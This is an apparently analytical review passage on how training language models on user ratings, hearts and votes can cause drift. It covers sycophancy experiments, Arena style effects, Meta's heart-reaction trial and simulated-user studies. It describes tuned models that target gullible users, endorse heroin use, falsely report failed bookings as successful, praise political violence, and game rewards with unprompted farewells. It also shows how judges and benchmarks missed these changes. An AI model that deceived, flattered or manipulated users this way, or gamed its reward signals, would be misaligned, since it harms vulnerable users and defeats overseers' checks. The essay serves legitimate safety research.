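*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on that situation, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read one reply, which either affirmed their actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

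Each participant saw only one version, so the ratings resemble a thumbs up more than a side-by-side choice. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points in the three experiments, an increase of 9 to 15%. In the first and third, participants who saw the sycophantic version were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. They also trusted it more.

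The sycophantic replies also made people more certain that they were right (by about one point on the seven-point scale after the live chat) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by about half a point). When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Participants often called the sycophantic models objective or fair. Their high ratings may therefore have been sincere, even though the replies had just shifted their judgement, and a company would not notice the problem from those ratings.

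Agreement seems to have raised these ratings with little contribution from tone. The first experiment also varied style, with some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect of its own on ratings of quality or on willingness to return. With 804 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect of style, but it easily detected the effect of agreement.

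Cheng and colleagues compared affirming replies with disapproving ones. They had no neutral condition because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear whether participants were rewarding affirmation or punishing criticism. Training on either preference would push a model away from criticising its users, but if participants were mostly punishing criticism, a reply that avoided the question of blame might do about as well as a flattering one. The study also measured only whether participants said they would return, not whether they did.

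### Ratings that users give their own conversations

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of ratings from ordinary use. It sampled over 500,000 conversations with Claude, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which the user had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. A language model flagged conversations with what the researchers call disempowerment potential, meaning that they could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. An assistant might do the first by confirming a user's theory that they are under surveillance, and the third by writing every message in a user's courtship.

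Conversations flagged as moderate or severe received a larger share of thumbs up than rated conversations as a whole. This held for all three kinds and in every subject area the researchers checked. It also held when users had visibly come to believe something false. But the share was well below the baseline when users had visibly acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its value judgements in a harmful way. In many of those conversations, users expressed regret, for instance about sending a message the assistant had drafted.

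Users do give harmful replies low ratings once they can see the harm. When someone sends a message the assistant drafted and the result is disastrous, their thumbs down gives the company information that no annotator could have got from reading the draft. But users who pick up a false belief from a reply don't know it is false, so they leave a thumbs up. Ratings must also miss many harms like the disastrous message, because users usually rate a reply before they see its consequences.

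These are correlations among people who chose to rate, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The researchers also found that the proportion of flagged conversations rose over the year, but they could not attribute the rise to any particular model. One of their possible explanations is that as assistants make fewer basic errors, fewer people leave feedback about errors, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the feedback. The data can then shift toward topics where ratings are least trustworthy, even if no individual rates differently.

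A company doesn't have to pass this preference on to its assistant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft 32 replies to each, and used a reward model to pick the best of N. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The rate of disempowering replies among those it picked changed little as N grew. That is better than raising the rate, but such a reward model won't correct an assistant that already gives disempowering replies.

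Return visits and long conversations could carry a similar bias. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI use, cites work in which conversations tended to last longer when the chatbot endorsed the user's delusions. Again, it is unclear whether the endorsement lengthened the conversations, since people with the most elaborate delusions may both talk longer and draw more endorsement.

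### Formatting and tone in public votes

Agreement is only one of the things that can win a vote. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, shows visitors two anonymous replies to their prompt and ranks models by the results. It gives each model a score and assumes that the chance of winning depends on the difference between scores, much as a reward model does for individual replies. To find out how much presentation contributes, its operators add style to the formula:

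chance that A wins = σ(score of A − score of B + weight × difference in style)

Style control is a correction that gives a model less credit for wins that its long or heavily formatted replies would predict. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the model ranking changed when the operators first applied this correction to length and formatting.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five classes of tone, from very negative to very positive, to an earlier adjustment for formatting. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for an expressive manner, then fell in the ranking, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Because LMArena adjusted for formatting, emojis and tone together, the shifts can't be attributed to emotion alone, but they do suggest that an expressive style as a whole wins votes.

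*VibeCheck* (2024), a method for finding differences in manner between models, found that humour and expressive emotional content went with winning Arena votes on writing tasks but with losing them on technical ones, where logical rigour mattered most. Voters also tended to prefer replies with less commentary on ethics. Llama 3 70B had the favoured traits, which may help explain why it did about as well in the votes as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus despite lower scores on standard tests.

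Presentation also strongly affects votes in newer arenas. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which compared ten models, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. When analyzed together, lists and bold text had a larger effect than length, and adjusting for style reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 365 rating points to 208. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. Many of the apparent effects overlapped, as expected when long answers also have more headings and lists. The effects of bold text and varied vocabulary held up best.

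Voters who favor longer answers may still be rewarding substance. A model that knows more may write longer answers, and Arena gives the example of worked reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better. Style control would wrongly deduct credit for that reasoning. In *RSI Arena*, the models that people rated highly also tended to have made more progress on standard tests, with a correlation of 0.73 before adjusting for style and 0.72 after. With only ten models, that correlation is just strong enough to distinguish from chance, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that votes reward little besides style.

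A preference for warmth also deserves a charitable reading. A person who has just lost a job may reasonably prefer a kind reply to an equally accurate curt one, and ratings are a good way for a company to learn this, which a guideline for annotators could easily miss. But the user gives the same thumbs up whether they valued the kindness or the assurance that their boss was entirely to blame. Training on that thumbs up will increase whichever of these the reward model can most easily detect.

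### The state of the rater

These studies look for the cause of a rating in the reply, the user's claim or the rater's role, but the rater's condition that day may also affect the rating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators who work under sustained stress may come to prefer different replies, perhaps ones that offer immediate and intense emotional validation. Their paper sets out definitions, predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but it contains no data showing that the bias exists.

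The argument itself is sound as far as it goes. A reward model fitted to comparisons learns an average over the states that raters were in:

average chance of preferring A to B = average over states s of σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

where r(A, s) is how much a rater in state s likes reply A. A mood matters here only if it changes how the two replies compare. Suppose that calm raters choose an emotionally intense reply half the time and strained raters 65% of the time, and that strained raters supply 40% of the labels. The average is then 56%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will estimate the 56% more precisely and never bring it back to 50%. Checks on whether annotators agree with one another won't reveal the problem either if the same working conditions affect them all.

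Evidence that strain changes preferences in this way is missing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from comparing ordinary replies. For their idea to hold, workers would have to carry strain over from moderation or labelling into comparing replies, or see distressing material while comparing them.

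Users' moods can also affect their ratings, and nobody controls the conditions in which they rate. Someone who writes to an assistant during a quarrel will probably rate the reply during the quarrel too. Unlike an annotator's fatigue, a user's distress often shows in the conversation, so a reward model can learn what distressed people like and apply it mainly to them. They may also have the most to lose from a reply that only soothes.

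### Intensity, anger and alarm

Very little of this evidence concerns the strength of emotion itself. Studies of sycophancy vary whether a reply takes the user's side, and the style experiment by Cheng and colleagues varied warmth, which can be mild. The closest evidence comes from Arena, where expressive replies did well on writing tasks but lost on technical ones, so voters can't be rewarding intensity in every context. Confidence is just as hard to isolate. The persuasive endorsements of misconceptions presumably sounded confident, but they were also fluent and detailed.

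There is even less evidence on hostile emotion. Few angry or alarming replies reach raters, probably because assistants seldom write them unprompted. The negative classes in LMArena's analysis of tone are a poor substitute, since they could include a sombre reply about a bereavement as easily as a contemptuous reply.

Anthropic's study comes closest to providing evidence. In a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, separate from the rated sample, Sharma, McCain and colleagues found groups of conversations in which the assistant harshly judged people in the user's life or in public life. It called them "pathetic" or "monsters" and praised plans to confront them with terms like "kill shot". The researchers class such conversations as potential distortions of value judgement, and in the rated sample that class received more thumbs up than average. But the class also includes calm verdicts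 and plain advice to leave a partner, so these figures don't show how users rated the contemptuous replies alone.

In nearly all of these conversations, the user asked for the assistant's verdict, often with a question such as "am I wrong". A reply that shows contempt for an ex-partner therefore also agrees with the user, and if such replies get good ratings, the agreement may be the only reason. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving people the same verdict on the same ex-partner, worded calmly for half of them and contemptuously for the rest.

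## Experiments with simulated users

Studies of how people rate replies can't show how a model changes over several rounds of training on those ratings. Testing this with real people would require repeatedly releasing a model that might be getting worse, and users might act on its advice. Researchers have therefore used one language model to play the user and rate replies, and trained another on those ratings. Such experiments can show that a kind of drift is possible and how it unfolds, but how well they can estimate its frequency in practice depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

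### A loop built on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest experiment of this kind in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small public model from Meta that had already gone through safety training, over many cycles. In each cycle, the model talked with simulated users, and a second language model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and discarded the rest. Training then made replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely, and the updated model began the next cycle.

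This is a closed loop, but the users' tastes stay fixed. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. A simpler method that only imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably. To stop the model from memorising particular users, the researchers had another model write about 130,000 opening situations and never used one twice in a run.

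They built four settings, each with a different reason for a bad reply to earn a good rating.

In the therapy setting, users describe a temptation such as gambling, theft or drug use. According to the rater's prompt, these users want the chatbot to approve. After training, the model told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small dose of heroin was a great idea on the night of a critic's visit.

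In the booking setting, the user wants a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool always returns an error that the user can't see. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. The lie pleases even users who aren't vain or gullible, because they don't know the booking failed until they arrive at the restaurant.

In the advice setting, users are considering a harmful step for the first time, such as skipping the medication that protects a transplanted organ. Another model estimates how likely the assistant's reply is to make them take that step. Users who take it tend to come back pleased and rate the next reply highly, so the assistant can get higher ratings by changing what users do. Training raised the share of users who took the step. Theory predicts an incentive to influence the rater, and here that incentive had an effect within a single conversation.

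In the political setting, the rater's prompt gives the user an ideology (liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right) and a preference for replies that match it. The model learned to infer the user's ideology from the question and to agree strongly. When one user suggested that political violence is sometimes necessary, the tuned model praised Stalin and said leaders who can't use violence are weaklings.

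That last reply matters because most research on ratings concerns pleasant replies, and here tuning on ratings produced a contemptuous one. But the reply also agreed with the simulated user, who was looking for an ally, so the experiment can't show whether contempt alone would have raised the rating.

In all four settings, the share of harmful conversations rose steeply. In the advice setting, the researchers counted users who took the harmful step; in the other three, a language model scored each conversation for harm or deception. Google's Gemma-2 models showed the same pattern at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, even though the researchers had put less work into adjusting the training for them.

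### When one user in fifty is gameable

In the first runs, every user rewarded harmful replies, a setup the researchers call highly unrealistic. In the therapy setting, they then mixed "gameable" users, who give positive feedback to harmful replies, with users who don't. When discussing overspending, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm the purchase, while the others wanted it to tell them not to buy. The model also received notes about each user, similar to those some assistants keep between chats. Notes on gameable users mentioned traits such as following suggestions without question.

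When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users about as much as when the share was larger, and it gave everyone else sound advice. When asked about trying methamphetamine, a model from these experiments advised against it, but it recommended the drug when two added lines described the user as dependent on the chatbot's guidance.

The covariance rule explains why ratings from the other 98% of users did so little to protect the gameable 2%. Tuning reweights the replies to each prompt separately. If the prompt reveals that the user is gameable, other users' ratings barely affect which reply to that prompt scores highest. Their ratings could protect the gameable user only if the model confused the two groups.

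How well the model must tell them apart depends on what a mistake costs. Let q be the chance that a user is gameable, given everything the model can see. A harmful reply earns more on average than a proper one if

q × gain with gameable users > (1 − q) × loss with other users

If the gain and the loss are equal, the harmful reply produces a net gain on average only when q, the probability that the user is gameable, is above one half. If 2% of users are gameable and nothing identifies them, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. But a clue that is 50 times as common among gameable users as among others raises the odds that a user is gameable from 2:98 to 100:98, which puts q just above one half.

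Notes that practically label the user as gullible make it easy for the model to identify gameable users, so Williams and colleagues tested variants without that label, in which half the users were gameable.

- When the only difference in the notes was a liking for red or for blue things, the model learned that users who liked red were gameable, and it did so faster than with the original notes. A description of someone as gullible may have made the model more careful at first.
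- When there were no notes and the two kinds of opening message were hard to tell apart, the model struggled to distinguish users after one message but had no trouble after two.
- When the openings were identical, it had to find out during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others.

Targeting was least precise in the last result, where one in five ordinary users also received harmful replies. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on the share of gameable users. By the formula above, when the model can't tell whether a user is gameable, a harmful reply has a lower expected reward if gameable users are rare. The experiments show targeting when 2% of users are gameable and the notes are explicit, and when half are gameable and the clues are faint. They don't show it when 2% are gameable and the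 clues are faint, which is probably the case closest to a real product.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a summary for the forum LessWrong, argues that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share. For comparison, a language model can talk about Paris even though far less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If that is right, a larger user base makes targeting easier, because even a tiny minority supplies plenty of examples. The argument is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by varying the number and the share separately.

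Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. The assistant usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. With users, the message and any stored notes give it information about the person who will rate the reply. Companies want user signals partly because they let companies tailor replies to each person, but the same information lets a model learn whom it can mislead.

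The measured harm also depended on the notes about users' gullibility. In the variants without these notes, the harm rate reached 100% for the most dangerous topics but levelled off at a lower value overall. The researchers traced the lower overall rate to their evaluator, which counted encouragement on milder topics, such as overeating, as harmful only if it was told that the user was gullible.

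### Safety data and judges as remedies

A company would not normally train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. First, they mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training, hoping the model would never begin to explore harmful replies. This made little difference, even when such examples made up 75% of the training data, probably because the examples concern other conversations. The model can learn from them to refuse familiar kinds of requests while still learning from the ratings that a particular sort of user likes encouragement.

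Their second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried asking it a simple yes-or-no question, giving it a long list of principles, and having it grade harm from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 removed. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and the versions' benefits did not add up when combined.

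In the booking setting, adding a judge as a filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. These users never hear about the error and may leave quite satisfied, whereas they would eventually have discovered a false claim of success. The judge failed to flag this behavior even though its input included the error message and its prompt explained that the user couldn't see it.

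There seem to be two different failures. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the subtle steering, and the model learned from it, as one would expect with an imperfect detector. In the therapy and political settings, the judge worked as intended, and the conversations it let through were much less harmful than the model's average output, yet the model still learned to give harmful replies.

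The theory of tuning doesn't predict this second failure. In the exact solution, each reply gains or loses probability according to its own reward, so a harmful reply that never earns a reward in training should gain nothing. But a neural network generalises from one reply to others, which Williams and colleagues offer as a possible explanation. If a slightly encouraging reply always does better than a neutral one, the model can learn that more encouragement is better and may extrapolate to replies that the judge would have removed. If this is correct, removing every harmful example is not enough. A developer would also have to make sure that acceptable replies closer to being harmful don't consistently earn higher ratings than other acceptable replies, which is much harder to check.

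### Tests that missed the change

The researchers also checked whether a developer using public benchmarks would have noticed the problem. They used two tests of sycophancy from Sharma, Tong and colleagues. In one, the user hints at an answer to a quiz question, and in the other, the user asks for feedback on a poem, argument or proof. For toxicity, they used RealToxicityPrompts, in which the model completes unfinished sentences and a classifier scores the results.

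Benchmark scores for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed. They rose slightly for the therapy and political models when all users were gameable, and stayed level for the booking model and for the therapy model trained on a mixed population. For the advice model, sycophancy fell while harmful behaviour rose. The therapy model trained with added safety data scored much better than before on the benchmarks, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the safety data had worked, but the model was still harmful in conversations with the simulated users.

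Part of the explanation is that benchmark questions contain no sign of a gameable user, so they never trigger the learned behaviour. One of the researchers guessed that adding such signs to the prompts would trigger it. The benchmarks also measure something other than this behaviour. A toxicity classifier finds no insult in a warm message supporting a relapse, and agreeing about a quiz question is very different from agreeing about heroin. The harmful behaviour did carry over to topics that the researchers had held out of training, and the advice model consistently lied about bookings, though it had never trained on them.

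*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with real people in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics in conversations about public policy, finance and health, and separately whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Some of the choices had real stakes. The experiments evaluate finished models and do not tune them on feedback. A developer could run such a test before and after tuning, which would detect much that a quiz misses. The test might still miss harm to a small group if few participants belonged to that group.

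Reading the model's reasoning would not have helped much either. Williams and colleagues took a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users and asked it to think in a hidden scratchpad before replying. In these notes, the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. In one deliberately extreme case, the prompt said that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill this person. The model still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts, usually by insisting that the doctors were wrong. Training had never included such notes, so it had not directly rewarded these justifications. It is unclear whether they reflect how the model arrived at its replies, but a reviewer would seldom have found an open intention to deceive in them.

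### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

In those experiments, users practically told the model what they wanted to hear. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a milder situation, in which a text has to win over a mixed audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they would buy, vote for or like.

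El and Zou trained the models in two ways. The first fine-tunes the model on the versions that the majority of simulated people chose. The second, called text feedback, also trains it to predict the comments those people wrote about both versions. Both methods use only one round of training, so the experiment tests drift without a feedback loop.

The abstract is misleading about the trade-off because, for sales and elections, it pairs the gain from one run with the harm from another. The 6.3% rise in sales comes from Llama tuned with the first method, and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama tuned with text feedback. In the figures below, each gain and harm come from the same run, and all runs used text feedback. A gain of 5 means the tuned model's text beat the untuned model's 55% of the time.

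| Task and what the test looks for | Qwen: gain | Qwen: share of texts, before and after | Llama: gain | Llama: share of texts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: populist language | 3.0 | 26.69% → 29.87% | 4.9 | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Elections: figures not in the source | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
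| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 7.5 | 1.60% → 1.86% | 2.4 | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Social media: figures not in the source | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Nine of the ten shares went up, but most of the changes are small. Each share is based on about a thousand texts, so the rise in unsafe encouragement from Llama means roughly 14 posts instead of 10, and Qwen's rise in misrepresentation means 13 pitches instead of 9. Differences of that size could easily be chance. The margin of error El and Zou report comes from running the same test three times, so it measures the evaluator's consistency, not how much the results would vary with different products or articles.

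The clearest change is in Qwen's social media posts, where the share with figures not in the source nearly tripled. El and Zou report this as a 188.6% increase in disinformation. Their test counts any post with a number that isn't in the article. That would include an invented statistic, but it also includes their own example, a post that gives a death toll of 80 where the article reports at least 78. On the same task, Llama's share fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular. An audience that likes posts with invented numbers should have pushed both models the same way, unless Llama's invented numbers were less appealing.

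Such differences are hard to interpret without a control model tuned on randomly chosen drafts. The comparison is with the untuned model, and fine-tuning a model on its own writing can change it even without selection by the audience. As a rough check, selection alone can at most double the share of any kind of text in one round of retraining from pairs. Under the first training method, the share of Qwen's posts with new figures rose from 1.66% to 3.97%, a little over double. With so few posts, the excess may be chance, but fine-tuning may also have added something that the audience never selected.

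El and Zou repeated all their experiments with a second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The tuned texts again won more often, and populist language and misrepresentation rose as before. But on average, the share of campaign statements with new figures did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

The increase in populist language is the most dependable result, since it occurred in all eight combinations of model, method and audience, and it is also the one closest to hostile emotion. One statement described the candidate as a defender of the Constitution before training, and as fighting the radical left's assault on it afterwards. The test detects charged phrases about taking back the country or fighting for the people, which may be angry or just clichéd. Even so, the result suggests that selection by a mixed audience can favour somewhat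 more combative writing, at least when the audience is GPT-4o-mini.

To check whether real people share these preferences, El and Zou showed paid participants pairs of sales texts by the untuned and tuned Llama. Participants chose the tuned version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. The calculated odds against chance are overstated because they treat all 925 choices as independent, when they came from 38 people and 49 products. Still, the tuned texts probably appealed more to people. The study doesn't show that people preferred misleading texts, since very few of the texts were misleading, and it covered only sales. El and Zou add that real users, unlike simulated ones, can look things up and penalize made-up claims.

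### How much rests on the simulated users

Critics can fairly object that the experimenters built these users to be exploitable. In the therapy setting, they told the rater explicitly that the user wants approval for a harmful decision. In the booking setting, they told the rater that the user doesn't like errors, and told the assistant that users won't know about an error unless it mentions one. They also told the assistant not to invent booking details, but it learned to invent them anyway. With such raters, it is not surprising that training led to harmful replies. El and Zou's simulated voters and shoppers are odd in another way, because their descriptions come from a collection of film characters that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

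Williams and colleagues reply that their simulated users need to resemble only a few real ones. If a model can find and target 2% of users, they argue, it doesn't matter how the other 98% behave. They give several reasons to expect such a minority: some people like validation, some rate a reply before its harm appears, some can't see what the assistant did, and some may deliberately reward bad behaviour. They say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. The conference version of the paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), calls the feedback "plausibly realistic" for certain minorities of users, which is more cautious than the first version's claim that it was realistic.

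This is a good answer to how many gameable users there must be, but it leaves open how real ones behave. The simulated ones reliably reward harmful replies, and every simulated conversation gets a rating, whereas real users rarely react. The large number of real conversations might make up for that. If 2% of the hundred thousand hearted conversations in Meta's training data came from gameable users, that would be two thousand examples. But only some of those hearts would be on harmful replies, and nobody has measured how many.

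Evidence from real people supports some of the simulated settings better than others. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the direction of the effect in the therapy setting, though not necessarily its size, because participants gave higher ratings to replies that took their side in a quarrel. The booking setting may be the most realistic, since anyone can be pleased by good news they can't check. Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on feedback can teach models to mislead real annotators about factual questions and code. The advice setting seems the least well supported because it assumes that people who take a harmful step come back happy. In Anthropic's data, users who had visibly acted on the assistant's advice in a harmful way gave fewer thumbs up than average.

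Better simulators would help, but it isn't obvious how to recognise one. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports that training a simulator to match the content of real users' messages doesn't necessarily make its messages harder to tell from real ones. The paper does not settle whether a simulator that writes like a person also reasons like one. When an assistant is tuned on simulated feedback, how the simulator reasons matters more than how it writes, because the assistant learns from what the simulated user rewards.

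Model size adds further uncertainty. The tuned models that either team tested for harm have between 2 and 27 billion parameters and date from 2024 or 2025. A more capable assistant would probably be better at spotting a gameable user from faint clues, which would make harm more likely. It would probably also start with more thorough safety training, and its developer could use a much better judge than GPT-4o-mini, both of which would make harm less likely. The Gemma-2 results cover only a modest range of sizes, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

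The experiments may differ most from practice in how heavily they weight user ratings. Williams and colleagues scored each reply only by the user's rating, apart from a small penalty on length. Meta gave hearts a weight of at most 0.3, alongside helpfulness and safety rewards for the same replies. A safety score of that kind counts against a harmful reply in the same conversation where the user would reward it, which examples from other conversations can't do. Neither of the teams that simulated users tried a user signal at such a low weight.

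## Live trials on real users

Companies have also trained models on the reactions of real users, usually as only one part of the reward. The most informative trial is Meta's test of heart reactions. Han and colleagues trained three models that differed only in the weight given to hearts, gave each model to users, and examined how the replies had changed.

### The heart-reaction trial

All three models started from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. After training, the researchers randomly assigned each Meta AI user to one model and counted hearts over at least a million prompts per model.

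| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Replies that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals in offline tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

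The aggressive model received about 280 more hearts per million prompts than the baseline. Among the ten most common uses of the assistant, the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where hearts had also been most frequent in the training data.

The tuned models sounded more cheerful, according to a sentiment classifier and the researchers' own reading, and used more exclamation marks. When a user said thanks, the baseline wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while the tuned model wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Average length changed by at most 2%, so longer answers do not explain the extra hearts.

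This is a fairly mild drift toward pleasant emotion. Han and colleagues report no test of sycophancy, so it is unclear whether the tuned models also flattered users more. They did find that the heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so it would have done little to discourage warm but false replies. Relationship support would be the natural place to look for flattery, because hearts rose a lot there and Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that people prefer replies that take their side in a quarrel.

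### How farewells earned hearts

Farewells increase because of when users give hearts. A user who has got what they wanted says thanks, the assistant says goodbye, and the user taps the heart before leaving. Both the farewell and the heart happen because the user is satisfied and about to leave. But the heart predictor's only input is the text of the conversation, so it can learn to predict a heart from the farewell itself.

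Tuning then reinforces whichever draft reply has the highest predicted chance of a heart. If the user says hello, a reply wishing them a wonderful day can now score higher than an offer of help. Earlier assistants presumably seldom answered a greeting with a goodbye, so the predictor had little training data showing that users would find this odd. In one published sample, a user greets the assistant partway through a conversation and the tuned model answers that it was nice chatting. In some conversations with the aggressive model, the user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye every time.

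Han and colleagues class the increase in farewells as reward hacking (raising the measured reward without serving its purpose) only in the aggressive model, because the moderate one didn't repeat its goodbyes. Their figures are less favourable to the moderate model, whose farewells rose about three-fifths as much as the aggressive model's while the hearts it received rose only a third as much. Both tuned models also ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

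The farewells themselves can explain very little of the gain in hearts. In the training data, messages with "bye" received hearts at twice the average rate. If the added farewells also received hearts at that rate, an increase of 2.1 percentage points in such replies would raise the overall heart rate by about 2%, compared with the observed increase of 28%.

The warmer tone probably explains much of the rest, but shorter conversations could also contribute, because the trial measured hearts per prompt. Suppose that 1,000 conversations of ten prompts each produce ten hearts, a rate of 0.1%. If the assistant ends each conversation after eight prompts and users still leave ten hearts at the end, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%, although no user is happier. Han and colleagues don't report how long conversations lasted with each model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

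The model trained on this signal says goodbye early and asks fewer questions, which probably shortens conversations. People who worry about training on user reactions often expect the opposite, an assistant that keeps users talking. The drift may still be a problem for other reasons.

### Trading hearts against other rewards

The researchers trained on the helpfulness, safety and heart rewards as separate tasks, each with its own prompts, so the weights on these rewards do not combine three scores for each reply. The safety reward applied to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and the heart reward to ordinary messages from users. The safety reward therefore did not score the replies that the heart predictor scored. Williams and colleagues similarly mixed safety examples into training on simulated users, but those examples did little to prevent harm.

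Some loss of safety was likely because users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even an appropriate one. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the heart data with a small safety classifier, but it hardly helped, so they relied on the safety reward instead. Safety violations then rose slightly, by a little over one percentage point at both weights on hearts, and the rise was no larger at the higher weight.

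Helpfulness fell more for the aggressive model than for the moderate one. Han and colleagues report drops of 16% and 4%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary and only differences count. If the scores follow the σ formula, the aggressive model's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive model's about 56% of the time. They would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate model's just under 52% of the time, so the moderate model lost very little by this measure. Both figures come from a reward model that imitates annotators, and the researchers report no human comparison of the three models' replies.

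The researchers also found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, which is part of their case for using hearts. This seems at odds with the fall in helpfulness. They attribute the fall to the limited amount of training, since putting more effort into one reward leaves less for the others. Another possible reason is that strong tuning pushes the model toward the replies with the highest predicted chance of a heart. Those replies may be unhelpful, as an unprompted goodbye is, even if helpful replies earn more hearts on average.

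Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights and looking at the results. As a better method for future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. A farewell would meet that condition if the user were leaving, but not if they had just arrived.

A company can also apply such conditions when it chooses which version to keep. *SAGE* (2026) describes a loop of this kind for Ash, a mental health support chatbot from Slingshot AI. The loop rewrites the chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) but not the model's weights. In each cycle, the company tests one to three clinically reviewed candidate prompts on real users. It first excludes any that do worse on offline tests of safety or sycophancy, then adopts the one that most increases the share of users who return the next day. If none does better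 than the current prompt, the company keeps the current one.

With weighted rewards, a large enough gain in hearts can outweigh a loss of safety. A gate like Ash's doesn't allow that trade, because no gain in return visits can make up for a failed test. But the gate catches only the problems its tests detect, and benchmark scores barely changed when Williams and colleagues tested their manipulative models.

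### How well predicted reactions hold up

Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were linked to retention. More hearts were associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The odds were 5% higher for a ten-point increase in the share of thumbs up and 7% lower for the same increase in thumbs down. These figures account for how much each person used the assistant on the first day, but they are still correlations between users.

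The stronger part of their case is that the heart predictor could forecast the results of live tests. They took ten earlier versions of the chat model, none of them tuned for hearts, and scored each one's replies to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rate when Meta tested these versions on users. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.8 and 0.99, but even 0.8 would be useful. A company could block a release predicted to lower the heart rate before any user saw it. The researchers say the predictor should be used this way only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it mostly measures positive tone.

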